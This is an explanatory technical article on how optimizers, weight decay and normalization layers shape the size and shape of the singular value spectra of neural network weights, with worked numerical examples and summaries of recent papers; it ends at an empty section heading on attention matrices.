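# How optimizers, weight decay and normalization shape the singular values of neural network weights

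## What a weight spectrum measures and how a training step changes it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, most of which multiply a list of numbers by a matrix. The entries of these matrices are the network's weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's error on its training data. The optimizer is the rule for computing each step.

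The singular values of a weight matrix are non-negative numbers that measure how much the matrix stretches its input in each independent direction. Researchers often use them to rank what the network has learned, treating the largest values as important and the smallest as noise. The values also depend on the optimizer, weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) and normalization layers (which rescale the signals between layers). Some of these influences change the singular values without changing the network's outputs.

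### Modes

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of modes. Each mode consists of a singular value σᵢ, a right singular vector vᵢ on the input side and a left singular vector uᵢ on the output side. All the vectors have length one, the v's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u's. Mode i takes the part of an input x along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The weight spectrum is the list of singular values in descending order.

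Large singular values matter most for approximating W. If you keep only k modes, the k with the largest singular values give the smallest total squared error in the entries, as Eckart and Young proved in 1936. This is why people compress matrices by dropping the smallest singular values. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) states the usual interpretation, that small singular values contribute so little next to the large ones that one can ignore them.

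The theorem is about the entries of W, but a layer's output also depends on its inputs. Removing mode i changes the output for input x by σᵢ times the component of x along vᵢ. A mode with singular value 4 whose input component is usually 0.1 therefore contributes about 0.4, less than half as much as a mode with singular value 1 and a component of 1. Ranking modes by singular value is correct when inputs spread evenly over all directions, but real inputs may not. Finding out which modes matter most in a given network requires removing them and measuring the harm.

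The habit also comes from picturing a weight matrix as a store of facts. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model parts of a transformer (the architecture behind language models) as a sum of products. Each product links a key vector, such as the one for "the United Nations headquarters is located in", to a value vector, such as the one for "New York City". If the keys are at right angles to each other and the values are too, this sum has the same form as a singular value decomposition, but the modes of a decomposition need not correspond to individual facts. When the matrix stores every fact equally strongly, all the nonzero singular values are equal, and rotating the keys and values together gives another valid decomposition of the same matrix, in which a single mode can combine several facts.

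### Size, shape and the usual measures

The size of a spectrum is the overall scale of its singular values, and its shape is the ratios between them. The spectra (4, 2, 1, 1) and (40, 20, 10, 10) have the same shape, but the second is ten times larger. A spectrum is flat if its singular values are nearly equal and concentrated if a few are much larger than the rest.

The spectral norm, the largest singular value, measures size. It is the most by which the matrix can stretch any input. Two other measures describe shape:

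- Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest.
- Effective rank comes from dividing the singular values by their sum, so that they form a probability distribution, and taking the exponential of that distribution's entropy. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) interprets it as the number of components that contribute meaningfully.

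Both equal 1 when the matrix has a single nonzero singular value, and both equal the ordinary rank when all the nonzero values are the same.

A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 22/16 = 1.375, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the largest square. To get the effective rank, we divide the values by their sum, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These proportions have an entropy of 1.75 bits, so the effective rank is 2^1.75, or about 3.36. Some researchers square the singular values before normalizing them, which changes the proportions to 16/22, 4/22, 1/22 and 1/22 and lowers the effective rank to about 2.28.

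| Measure | (4, 2, 1, 1) | One value of 10, ninety-nine values of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 4 | 10 |
| Stable rank | 1.375 | 1.99 |
| Effective rank, squared values | 2.28 | 20 |
| Effective rank, plain values | 3.36 | 88 |

The second column shows how much the measures can differ. One large value keeps the stable rank near 2 even though ninety-nine other modes are active, but it barely lowers the plain effective rank. For any spectrum, the stable rank is the lowest of the three, the squared effective rank is in the middle, and the plain effective rank is the highest. Ties occur only when all the nonzero values are equal.

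Papers call both conventions effective rank. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, and Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, compute it from the plain values, as does *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*. Wang and colleagues square the values first. All four cite the same 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli for the definition. Other papers use further variants. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* replaces the entropy with a simpler one, which would give 2.91 for the values 4, 2, 1, 1. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, report an entropy of the squared values on a scale from 0 to 1.

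Goyal and Ramkumar report the same result as Wang's group on how two optimizers affect effective rank, but the two groups computed different quantities. One paper can therefore confirm the other on which optimizer gives the higher value, but the values themselves are not comparable.

### What a small update does

Suppose a training step adds a small matrix E to W. In W's singular basis, W is diagonal, with its singular values σᵢ on the diagonal, and E has entries eᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀE vⱼ. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) states that if the singular values are distinct and positive, each σᵢ changes by eᵢᵢ to first order, meaning up to terms of the size of E squared. At this order, the off-diagonal entries only rotate the singular vectors.

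Goyal and Ramkumar derive this by finding which updates leave the spectrum unchanged. Two matrices have the same singular values exactly when rotations or reflections of the input and output spaces turn one into the other. In the basis of W's singular vectors, a tiny rotation on each side changes W by AΣ − ΣB, where Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values and A and B are antisymmetric (swapping an entry's two indices flips its sign). An antisymmetric matrix has zeros on its diagonal, so these rotations cannot produce a diagonal entry. They can produce any pair of off-diagonal entries eᵢⱼ and eⱼᵢ if σᵢ² and σⱼ² differ, because the pair gives two equations in two unknowns, aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ, which then have a solution.

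For a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 4, 2, 1 and 1, adding 0.1 to the first entry raises the top singular value from 4 to 4.1. Adding 0.1 in row one, column two instead changes the top two singular values from 4 and 2 to 4.0017 and 1.9992. That update mostly rotates the first two singular vectors, by about one degree on the output side and two degrees on the input side.

The two values of 1 are an exception. *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) notes that the rotations grow as two singular values approach each other, and that repeated values must be treated separately, as a shared subspace. An off-diagonal 0.1 between the two 1s splits them into 1.05 and 0.95, a first-order change. Exact ties are rare in trained matrices, but a near tie behaves much the same way once the update is larger than the gap between the two values.

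If an n by n matrix has distinct singular values, only n of the n² independent directions for an update change the spectrum to first order. A random update therefore puts on average 1/n of its squared size in those n directions. Li and colleagues prove that for an m by n matrix, the change in the singular values is typically 1/√max(m, n) of the change in the weights. That is one half for a 4 by 4 matrix and 1.6 percent for a matrix 4,096 wide, a normal width in a language model. So even a small random update looks almost spectrum-preserving, and the observation that a training method "mostly rotates" the weights is close to uninformative until someone compares it with the random case.

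Trained updates change the spectrum somewhat more than that. Li and colleagues fine-tuned existing models (continued training them on a narrower task) and compared the total change in singular values with the total change in weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, a language model of that width, the ratio was 3 to 4 percent for three methods that put no constraint on the spectrum and about 11 percent for a fourth, MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest modes. Goyal and Ramkumar tracked a small 12-layer language model as it trained from scratch. The share of each update that went into rotation was so close to one that they had to plot it on a logarithmic scale, but every optimizer they tried put more of its update on the diagonal than a random update would.

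A small diagonal share can still reshape a spectrum, because consistent pushes add up over thousands of training steps. Weight decay, the extreme case, subtracts a small multiple of W, which is purely diagonal in W's own basis. Second-order terms also accumulate. An update with an all-zero diagonal adds its own squared size to the sum of squared singular values, so the 0.1 in row one, column two raises that sum from 22 to 22.01. *Pion* (2026) avoids this growth by multiplying W on both sides by exact rotations instead of adding to it, which leaves the singular values unchanged.

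Li and colleagues tested how much of fine-tuning depends on rotations of the singular vectors alone. They took their fine-tuned models, kept the new singular vectors and restored the old singular values. At the largest adapter sizes, every score stayed within one percentage point of the fine-tuned model's score, across language models and an image generator. In these cases, what the models gained in fine-tuning was almost entirely in the directions of the singular vectors, which the spectrum does not measure. The singular values had barely moved during fine-tuning, so restoring them changed little, and the result does not show that the same replacement would work on a network trained from scratch.

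### Optimizers and normalization layers

Write G for the gradient, the matrix that gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of a step. Three optimizers recur in the literature on weight spectra:

- SGD (stochastic gradient descent): W ← W − ηG, with G computed on a small random batch of data.
- AdamW: W ← W − η·M/(√V + ε) − ηλW, where M and V are running averages of G and of its squared entries, ε is a tiny constant, and the square root and division act on each entry separately.
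- Muon: W ← W − η·PQᵀ, where PSQᵀ is the singular value decomposition of a running average of G.

The term ηλW in AdamW is decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction, separately from the gradient update. Muon's original rule has no such term, but *MeqMuon* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues with adding one in 2025 for training large language models. According to the same paper, Muon updates only the weight matrices of the hidden layers, and AdamW updates everything else, including the embeddings that turn words into vectors, so a "Muon-trained" model is trained with both optimizers.

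The matrix PQᵀ is the polar factor of the running average. It keeps the singular vectors and sets every nonzero singular value to one. Qu and colleagues explain that Muon approximates this matrix with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, so the singular values are only nearly equal. These values form the update spectrum, which is the set of singular values of one step. A flat update spectrum does not imply a flat weight spectrum, because the step's effect on W depends on how its directions line up with W's, by the diagonal rule above.

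A normalization layer rescales the list of signals from an earlier layer to a standard size. One common version divides the list by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13) after the division. So if such a layer directly follows W, doubling W changes nothing downstream. This property, called scale invariance, means that the network's outputs don't depend on the overall scale of the spectrum.

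### Three senses of "independent of the learned function"

Doubling a weight matrix W in front of a normalization layer doubles every singular value but leaves the network's outputs identical on every input, which can be proved by algebra alone. The spectrum can therefore change while the function the network has learned stays exactly the same.

In a looser sense, two networks compute the same function if they give identical outputs on the training data. Qu and colleagues study a single linear layer trained on one pair, an input x with target y. They prove that a simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and an idealized Muon reach different matrices that both map x to y exactly. With x = (3, 1) and y = 1, the sign-based method ends at (0.25, 0.25) and Muon at (0.3, 0.1). Both return 1 on the training input, but on the new input (1, 3) the first returns 1 and the second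 0.6, so they differ as functions outside the training data. Each matrix has one singular value, 0.354 for the sign-based method and 0.316 for Muon, and 0.316 is the smallest possible for a matrix that fits the data.

Equal loss is the weakest of the three. Loss is an average over examples, so models that do well on different examples can have the same loss. Suppose two facts are equally common. A model that gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5 has about the same cross-entropy loss (the standard loss for language models) as one that gives one correct answer 0.9 and the other 0.28. Wang and colleagues found this kind of difference between optimizers in a one-layer model where a fifth of the facts made up four fifths of the data. At comparable loss, plain gradient descent left a wide gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts, while Muon left a much smaller one. If two models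 have equal loss but different spectra, the difference in spectra may therefore accompany a real difference in what they have learned.

Benchmark scores are even more loosely tied to the weight spectrum, because a score usually counts right answers on one narrow set of questions. Li and colleagues compared six fine-tuning methods that often reached competitive scores on the new task. The methods differed more persistently in how much they damaged the original model's abilities. LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to frozen weights, limited this damage most consistently, while PiSSA, which trains the largest modes directly, often caused more of it.

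## How normalization and weight decay set the size of the spectrum

When a weight matrix is scale-invariant, the training data do not determine its overall scale. Trained matrices still settle at definite sizes, which under AdamW depend mostly on the learning rate and weight decay. They reach these sizes even when the data contain nothing to learn.

### Scale invariance and the gradient

When a normalizer directly follows a weight matrix W, the loss L is scale-invariant in W, meaning that L(cW) = L(W) for every positive c. Multiplying W by c multiplies both the layer's output and the root mean square that the normalizer divides it by, so c cancels.

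This constrains the gradient in two ways (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024, *Rotational Equilibrium*). First, stretching or shrinking W doesn't change the loss, so the gradient G is perpendicular to W, meaning that the products of their matching entries sum to zero. Second, the gradient shrinks as the weights grow. If W doubles in size, a small change of fixed length turns it by only half the angle, so the change has half the effect on the loss and G is half as large.

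The toy loss w₁/√(w₁² + w₂²) depends only on the direction of (w₁, w₂). Its gradient at (3, 4) is (0.128, −0.096), which is perpendicular to the weights because 3 × 0.128 − 4 × 0.096 = 0. Doubling the weights to (6, 8) halves the gradient to (0.064, −0.048).

Because G is perpendicular to W, σ₁g₁₁ + … + σₙgₙₙ = 0, where gᵢᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ. An SGD step changes each σᵢ by −ηgᵢᵢ to first order, so if some singular values grow, others have to shrink, and to this order the sum of their squares stays constant. Without weight decay, every SGD step on such a matrix still makes the spectrum larger, because by Pythagoras the full step adds η²‖G‖² to the sum of squares, where ‖G‖² is the sum of the squared entries of G.

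With some normalizers, even the shape of the spectrum can change without affecting the outputs. Layer normalization rescales all of a layer's outputs by the same number, but batch normalization rescales each output separately, using its spread over a batch of examples. As Kosson and colleagues point out, batch normalization therefore makes each row of W scale-invariant on its own. For example, multiplying the first row of a 2 by 2 identity matrix by 10 changes the singular values from (1, 1) to (10, 1), but the batch-normalized outputs stay the same.

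### The equilibrium norm under AdamW

Adam divides each gradient entry by its own typical size. Ignoring momentum (the averaging of recent gradients), each weight therefore moves by about η per step, however large or small the gradient is. Suppose the direction of these moves is random. The moves then cancel on average, but their squares add up, so the mean squared weight s² grows by η² per step. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, which removes about 2ηλs². The two effects balance when

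η² = 2ηλs², which gives s = √(η/(2λ)).

Kosson and colleagues derive the same result with momentum included. Momentum spreads the effect of each gradient over many steps but does not change its total contribution. The equilibrium norm of the matrix is s times the square root of the number of weights.

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the typical weight is √0.005, or 0.071. Raising λ to 0.4 halves it to 0.035, and every singular value also halves if the shape of the spectrum stays the same.

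The balance takes time to establish. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, show that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates over about the last 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. At η = 0.001, that is 10,000 steps for λ = 0.1 and 2,500 for λ = 0.4. After a much shorter run, the size of the weights still clearly depends on their initial size.

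Under SGD, the equilibrium norm instead scales with the fourth root of η/λ, because the gradient, and therefore the step, shrinks as the weights grow. Raising λ fourfold then shrinks the spectrum by a factor of only 1.41. The SGD formula also contains the size of the gradient, so the equilibrium norm depends on the data and the layer's position in the network, unlike in AdamW's formula.

The AdamW derivation needs updates that, on average, point neither along W nor against it, so it does not strictly need scale invariance. In *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, Chou (2025) disputes the argument from perpendicular updates and derives a stable norm from the simpler assumption that the updates become independent of the weights late in training.

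*Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (Ding, 2026) seems to contradict the random-walk picture. Ding trained a language model with 70 million parameters and split the change in its squared weights into three terms: alignment between the updates and the existing weights, the squared length of the updates, and weight decay. In the first 5,000 steps, alignment made up 88 to 94 percent of the total and squared length about 4 percent. Ding interprets the alignment as the learning signal.

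But momentum produces alignment even from noise, because each update repeats part of the earlier updates, which W already contains. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this effect under purely random gradients. At the usual momentum of 0.9, the formula gives an alignment term about 18 times the squared-length term. Ding measured a ratio of about 20 early in the run, so noise and momentum could account for most of the alignment at that stage. The ratio was about 33 by the end, so a real signal could account for more of the alignment by then.

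### Changing the size but not the function

At equilibrium, each update mostly rotates W, treated as one long vector of its entries. The angle per step is about √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)) radians, where β is the momentum setting. Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium. They measured the rotation in an image classifier trained with SGD and a version of GPT-2 trained with AdamW, and in every scale-invariant layer the angle per step converged to the value from their formulas.

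| η = 0.001, β = 0.9 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square weight | 0.071 | 0.035 |
| Root-mean-square singular value, 512 by 512 matrix | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Approach time | 10,000 steps | 2,500 steps |
| Rotation per step | 0.19° | 0.37° |

Raising λ alone therefore halves the singular values and doubles the speed at which the matrix changes direction, so the two runs will generally learn different functions. Changing only the size of the singular values requires raising η and lowering λ by the same factor, because the rotation speed depends on the product ηλ and the size depends on the ratio η/λ.

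Wang and Aitchison prove an exact version of this for a network in which all the weights are scale-invariant. For example, suppose one run uses η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, and a second uses η = 0.0005 and λ = 0.2. If the second run also starts from the same random weights divided by two and doubles ε, the tiny constant in Adam's denominator, the two networks give identical outputs on every input at every training step, but every singular value in the second is half as large.

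In a real language model the match is looser. Wen and colleagues compared two AdamW runs, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The training losses nearly overlapped, while the norms roughly doubled for one layer's query and key matrices, which determine how strongly a transformer relates one word to another. The similar losses don't establish that the two models produce identical outputs.

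Keeping ηλ fixed does not always preserve performance. When Kosson and colleagues did so with a small image classifier, its accuracy still varied. Weight decay usually doesn't apply to biases and normalization gains, so a higher η makes them change faster relative to the weight matrices.

### Spectra in language models

The equilibrium formula gives only the total size of a matrix. In *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at individual singular values. They trained eight-layer LLaMA-style models, 512 wide, with AdamW on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up so that the weights could settle, then plotted the singular values of the feed-forward matrices (the ones outside the attention mechanism), averaged over layers.

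Doubling the weight decay λ lowered the whole singular value spectrum by a factor of about √2. Raising λ and the learning rate η by the same factor left the spectrum nearly unchanged. In these models, every singular value scales with √(η/λ), and the shape of the spectrum hardly changes.

Fan and colleagues judged the shape by eye because they found that no single number described the spectrum well. Small changes in shape would be hard to see in averaged curves, so the result doesn't rule out that weight decay also affects the shape, especially in other kinds of matrices.

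They also found that, at fixed η and λ, the top singular value grew roughly as the width to the power 0.75 in models with widths from 256 to 2,048. In a square matrix with independent random entries of fixed size, it would grow only as the width to the power 0.5. Going from 256 to 2,048 therefore multiplies the top singular value by about 4.8, but it multiplies the root-mean-square singular value by only 2.8 if the typical weight stays at √(η/(2λ)). The stable rank then grows by a factor of 2.8, compared with 8 for the random matrix. The shape of the spectrum can thus be nearly the same across learning rates and weight decays but differ between a narrow model and a wide one.

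In another experiment, they trained models over a grid of learning rates η and weight decays λ. The good settings formed a diagonal ridge, on which a higher λ went with a lower η, and models along it reached almost identical final losses. If √(η/λ) still sets the size of the spectrum, moving along the ridge by raising λ fourfold and cutting η fourfold would make every singular value about four times smaller while barely changing the loss.

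### Spectra from random data

Fan and colleagues then built a network of two square matrices, W_in and W_out, with a ReLU between them (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero). They gave it random inputs and, instead of computing a loss, drew the gradient at its output at random, independently of the input, so the network had no relationship to learn. They trained it with AdamW for 20,000 steps at widths from 256 to 2,048.

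The typical weight still settled at a value roughly proportional to √(η/λ). As in the language models, the top singular values matched across widths when √(η/λ) shrank in proportion to width^−0.75.

So a matrix can reach a stable size, and have a top singular value that grows with width in the familiar way, without having learned anything. These two features in a trained model are therefore not evidence of learned content. But the experiment does not show that a language model's spectrum is entirely noise. Fan and colleagues compared how the top singular values scale, and two spectra can scale alike but have different shapes and very different singular vectors.

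Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, made a more direct comparison using the output matrix of a real language model. This matrix turns the model's final signals into a score for each possible next word. They recorded its norm during training, then ran AdamW on random numbers in place of gradients, with the same weight decay and learning-rate schedule. The simulated and real norms matched throughout training when weight decay was strong and were close when it was weak.

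### Fixing the norm directly

If weight decay mainly sets the size of a matrix and, through it, how fast its weights rotate, an optimizer could control both directly. Kosson and colleagues tested this by holding the weight norms constant and rotating the weights by the equilibrium angle at each step. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained this way reached a loss of 3.18, the same as with AdamW. Without weight decay, the loss was 3.21.

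The exception was a translation model, whose score fell from 34.6 to 20.0 with its original settings because weight decay in the original run had been too weak for the weights to reach equilibrium. After light tuning, the score recovered to 34.7.

Wen and colleagues' method, Hyperball, applies the same idea to whole matrices. It records the starting norm R = √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²), takes a step of length ηR in the direction the base optimizer suggests, and rescales the result to norm R. The sum of squared singular values therefore never changes. Because of the way Hyperball draws the starting weights, a square matrix keeps a root-mean-square singular value of about 1, whatever the data. The individual singular values can still change relative to each other. (Methods that fix the spectral norm instead constrain only the top value.)

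Their analysis explains what the constraint replaces. Assuming random gradients with no preferred direction, they find that AdamW with weight decay settles into a rotation of

√(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + (1 − ηλ)β)) radians per step.

This agrees with Kosson and colleagues' formula except for the small ηλ term in the denominator. Muon's updates differ in length and in how they correlate over time, but the equilibrium size still scales with √(η/λ). Under Hyperball, the learning rate directly sets how far the weights rotate, which is close to η radians per step when the update is perpendicular to them.

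In models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20 to 30 percent more training text to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10 percent more to match Muon with weight decay. With Hyperball, the best learning rate also varied less between models of different sizes. Fixing the size of the spectrum in advance did no harm in these tests. However, the models reached different losses, so they do not compute the same function with rescaled weights.

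### Where the invariance is only approximate

Most transformers normalize the signal before a weight matrix W rather than after it. The layer's output is then added to the sum of earlier layers' outputs, so scaling W changes the layer's share of the total. If the sum so far is (1, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1), the total points at 45 degrees. Doubling W makes the total (1, 2), which points at 63 degrees, and a later normalizer cannot undo this change in direction. Wen and colleagues therefore treat scale invariance as an approximation for many matrices in language models.

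When the size of a matrix W affects the loss, the gradient can have a steady component along W. Kosson and colleagues show that this component acts like extra or reduced weight decay and shifts the equilibrium. In their image classifier, this effect slowed the rotation of the final layer, which has no normalizer after it. They also found that the weights of transformers without exact scale invariance often still rotate at close to the predicted speed.

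The normalizer also multiplies each normalized entry by its own learned factor, called a gain. Multiplying the next matrix W by c and dividing the gains by c leaves the function unchanged, so the spectrum of W alone does not show how strongly the layer scales its input. The same exchange works separately for each column of W and its gain, so it can change the shape of the spectrum as well as its size.

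Weight decay and the learning rate can hold a matrix at a size that is bad for the model if no learned gain compensates. Velikanov and colleagues showed this with the output matrix, where doubling the weights doubles the scores and makes the model more confident. They varied √(η/λ) at a fixed ηλ. With a learned gain, the matrix still went to its equilibrium norm, but the gain adjusted to offset it and the loss stayed stable. With the gain frozen, the loss worsened at extreme sizes, and the pressure to reduce the loss pulled the matrix away from equilibrium only at the smallest sizes.

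Even a normalizer directly after W is not perfectly invariant to the scale of W, because it adds a small constant under the square root in its denominator to avoid division by zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁵ and a signal whose mean square is 1, the constant changes the output by a few parts in a million. If the mean square is also 10⁻⁵, the normalized signal has a root mean square of 0.71 instead of 1, and doubling W raises it to 0.89.

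### Learning rates that end near zero

The learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, often to a hundredth of its peak or less. This lowers the equilibrium norm but lengthens the time needed to approach it. With λ = 0.1, lowering η from 0.001 to 0.00001 reduces the equilibrium weight from 0.071 to 0.0071 and lengthens the approach time from 10,000 steps to a million. The weights start to shrink, but more slowly than the equilibrium falls, so their final size depends on the schedule and the length of the run as well as on η and λ.

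Ding's model, for example, had λ = 0.01 and a peak η of 0.001, so its approach time at the peak was 100,000 steps, five times the length of the run. The equilibrium weight was 0.224 at the peak learning rate and 0.071 at the final learning rate, which was a tenth of the peak. The weights grew towards the equilibrium as it fell, and ended at 0.087.

The gradient shows the same imbalance. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) derives that for SGD on a normalized layer, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm tends to √(2λ/η), and gives an approximate version for AdamW. As the learning rate η approaches zero, this target ratio grows without limit. In a language model with 120 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the weight norm fell rapidly and the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. A rising gradient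 norm late in training can therefore result from the falling learning rate, without harder data or instability.

Defazio's correction multiplies λ by the current learning rate divided by the peak learning rate. Growth and shrinkage then both scale with η², so the equilibrium size no longer depends on the current learning rate. With this correction, the weight norm in the same language model became far more stable, most of the late rise in the gradient disappeared, and the loss was lower.

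*ScheduleFree+* (2026) adapts the correction for optimizers that choose their own learning rate during training. Because the peak learning rate isn't known in advance, the method doesn't divide by it, so each step shrinks the weights by η²λ instead of ηλ. Typical values of λ are between 5 and 50. At η = 0.001, a λ of 10 shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000 per step, a tenth of the shrinkage from ordinary AdamW with λ = 0.1. Predicting the size of a model's spectrum from its λ therefore also requires knowing the optimizer's exact update rule.

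## How weight decay changes the shape of the spectrum

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, decoupled weight decay on its own multiplies every singular value by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it shrinks the spectrum without changing its shape. The shape changes only when gradient updates offset this shrinkage more for some singular values than for others. This happens when some directions are missing from the training inputs, and when two matrices affect the output only through their product.

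### Directions missing from the training inputs

A layer's gradient G is a sum of terms δxᵀ, where x is an input to the layer and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If a direction v is perpendicular to every training input, every xᵀv is zero, so Gv = 0. SGD then changes Wv, the layer's response to v, only through weight decay. After t steps with learning rate η and weight decay coefficient λ, the response has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)ᵗ, or about exp(−ηλt). *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) derives the same factor for how the initial weights fade when the optimizer also uses momentum.

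With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the response falls to 0.37 of its initial value after 10,000 steps and to 0.007 after 50,000. With λ = 0, it keeps its random initial value throughout training.

Consider a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1. Suppose the gradient holds the first two constant, and the inputs have no component along the right singular vectors of the two 1s.

| Steps | Singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank, plain values |
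|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.375 | 3.36 |
| 10,000 | 4, 2, 0.37, 0.37 | 1.27 | 2.69 |
| 50,000 | 4, 2, 0.007, 0.007 | 1.25 | 1.92 |

The effective rank falls by more than 40 percent, while the stable rank barely changes. The outputs on the training data stay the same because no training input has a component along the fading directions. The outputs on new inputs can change. If a new input has a component of 1 along one of these directions, the matrix adds a random vector of length 1 to the output before decay, and one of length 0.007 after decay.

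Real inputs rarely avoid a direction completely, but weight decay also shrinks modes whose inputs are weak. Consider a linear layer with a squared-error loss, and let c be the mean square of the inputs along one right singular vector, independent of the other directions. If the data alone would set that singular value to s, SGD with weight decay settles where the two pulls cancel, at c(s − σ) = λσ, or

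σ = s·c/(c + λ).

For λ = 0.1, a mode with c = 1 keeps 91 percent of s, and a mode with c = 0.01 keeps 9 percent. The spectrum keeps its shape only if c is the same in every direction. The formula leaves out gradient noise, which keeps adding random values to the matrix. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) credits the idea that weight decay suppresses irrelevant directions to a 1991 paper by Krogh and Hertz.

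The exact result does not hold under Adam, because Gv = 0 depends on the entries in each row of G cancelling when multiplied by v. Suppose every input is a multiple of (3, 1), so that the direction v = (1, −3) is missing. The product of a gradient row such as (3, 1) with v is 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0. Adam divides each entry by its own typical size, which turns the row into roughly (1, 1), and the product becomes 1 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −2. Adam's steps therefore keep changing the response in the missing direction, and weight decay has to offset these changes as well as remove the initial values. The exception is an input coordinate that is always zero, because its column of G is also zero. Adam's step for that column is then zero, and the column decays exactly as it does under SGD.

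### Matrices that act only as a product

In a transformer, each attention head multiplies its inputs by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K and compares the results. In the basic design, the comparison depends only on the product W_KᵀW_Q. The head's value matrix W_V and output matrix P likewise affect the network only through their product PW_V.

For a product of two weight matrices, W = ABᵀ, weight decay acts on A and B separately. Under SGD, this is the same as adding a penalty of (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) to the loss, where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A.

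When the factors are single numbers a and b, many pairs have the same product w. Since (|a| − |b|)² is never negative, the penalty ½(a² + b²) is at least |w|, with equality when |a| = |b|. So if training finds the pair with the smallest penalty, the squared penalty on the factors becomes a penalty on |w|.

The same holds for matrices. Each singular value of W is σᵢ = uᵢᵀABᵀvᵢ, which is the dot product of Aᵀuᵢ and Bᵀvᵢ. A dot product is at most half the sum of the two squared lengths. The u's are perpendicular unit vectors, so the squared lengths of the Aᵀuᵢ add up to at most ‖A‖², and the same goes for B and the v's. Adding up over the modes gives

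σ₁ + … + σₙ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The two sides are equal if A has columns √σᵢuᵢ and B has columns √σᵢvᵢ. The smallest weight decay penalty over all factorizations of W is therefore λ times the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values.

Andriianov and colleagues credit this equivalence to a 2004 paper by Srebro and colleagues. Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to attention and proved that it begins to hold during training, well before the loss reaches a minimum. In idealized SGD with very small steps and no noise, the difference between AᵀA and BᵀB shrinks as exp(−2ηλt), and the two penalties are equal when it reaches zero. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the difference falls to 37 percent of its initial value after 5,000 steps.

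Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between W and a target matrix with singular values (5, 1, 0.3), and λ = 0.5. For each target value s, the best singular value σ of the product minimizes ½(s − σ)² + λσ. This gives s − λ, or zero if s is smaller than λ, so the product has singular values (4.5, 0.5, 0). A single matrix with the ordinary squared penalty would instead minimize ½(s − σ)² + ½λσ², which gives s/(1 + λ), or (3.33, 0.67, 0.2). The single matrix keeps the target's effective rank of 1.86 (computed from unsquared singular values), while the product's falls to 1.38.

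The smallest mode disappears because the gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor. If both factors of a mode have size a, the loss increases a at a rate of (s − a²)a and decay reduces it at a rate of λa. When s is below λ, decay is stronger at every positive a, so a falls to zero. In a single matrix, the loss increases the singular value σ at a rate of s − σ, which does not vanish as σ approaches zero, so σ settles above zero.

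The argument is weaker for AdamW. Kobayashi and colleagues show that if AdamW stops completely at small weights, it stops at the same point as it would with a squared penalty of strength ελ, where λ is the weight decay and ε is the constant in Adam's denominator. Their language models used ε = 10⁻⁸, so a weight decay of 0.1 would correspond to a penalty of only 10⁻⁹. In practice, gradients stay noisy and training never stops completely. Weight decay then balances the average gradient divided by its typical size, which amounts to a much larger penalty that differs from weight to weight. The derivation doesn't cover this case, so how much AdamW lowers the rank has to be measured.

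### Attention matrices in language models

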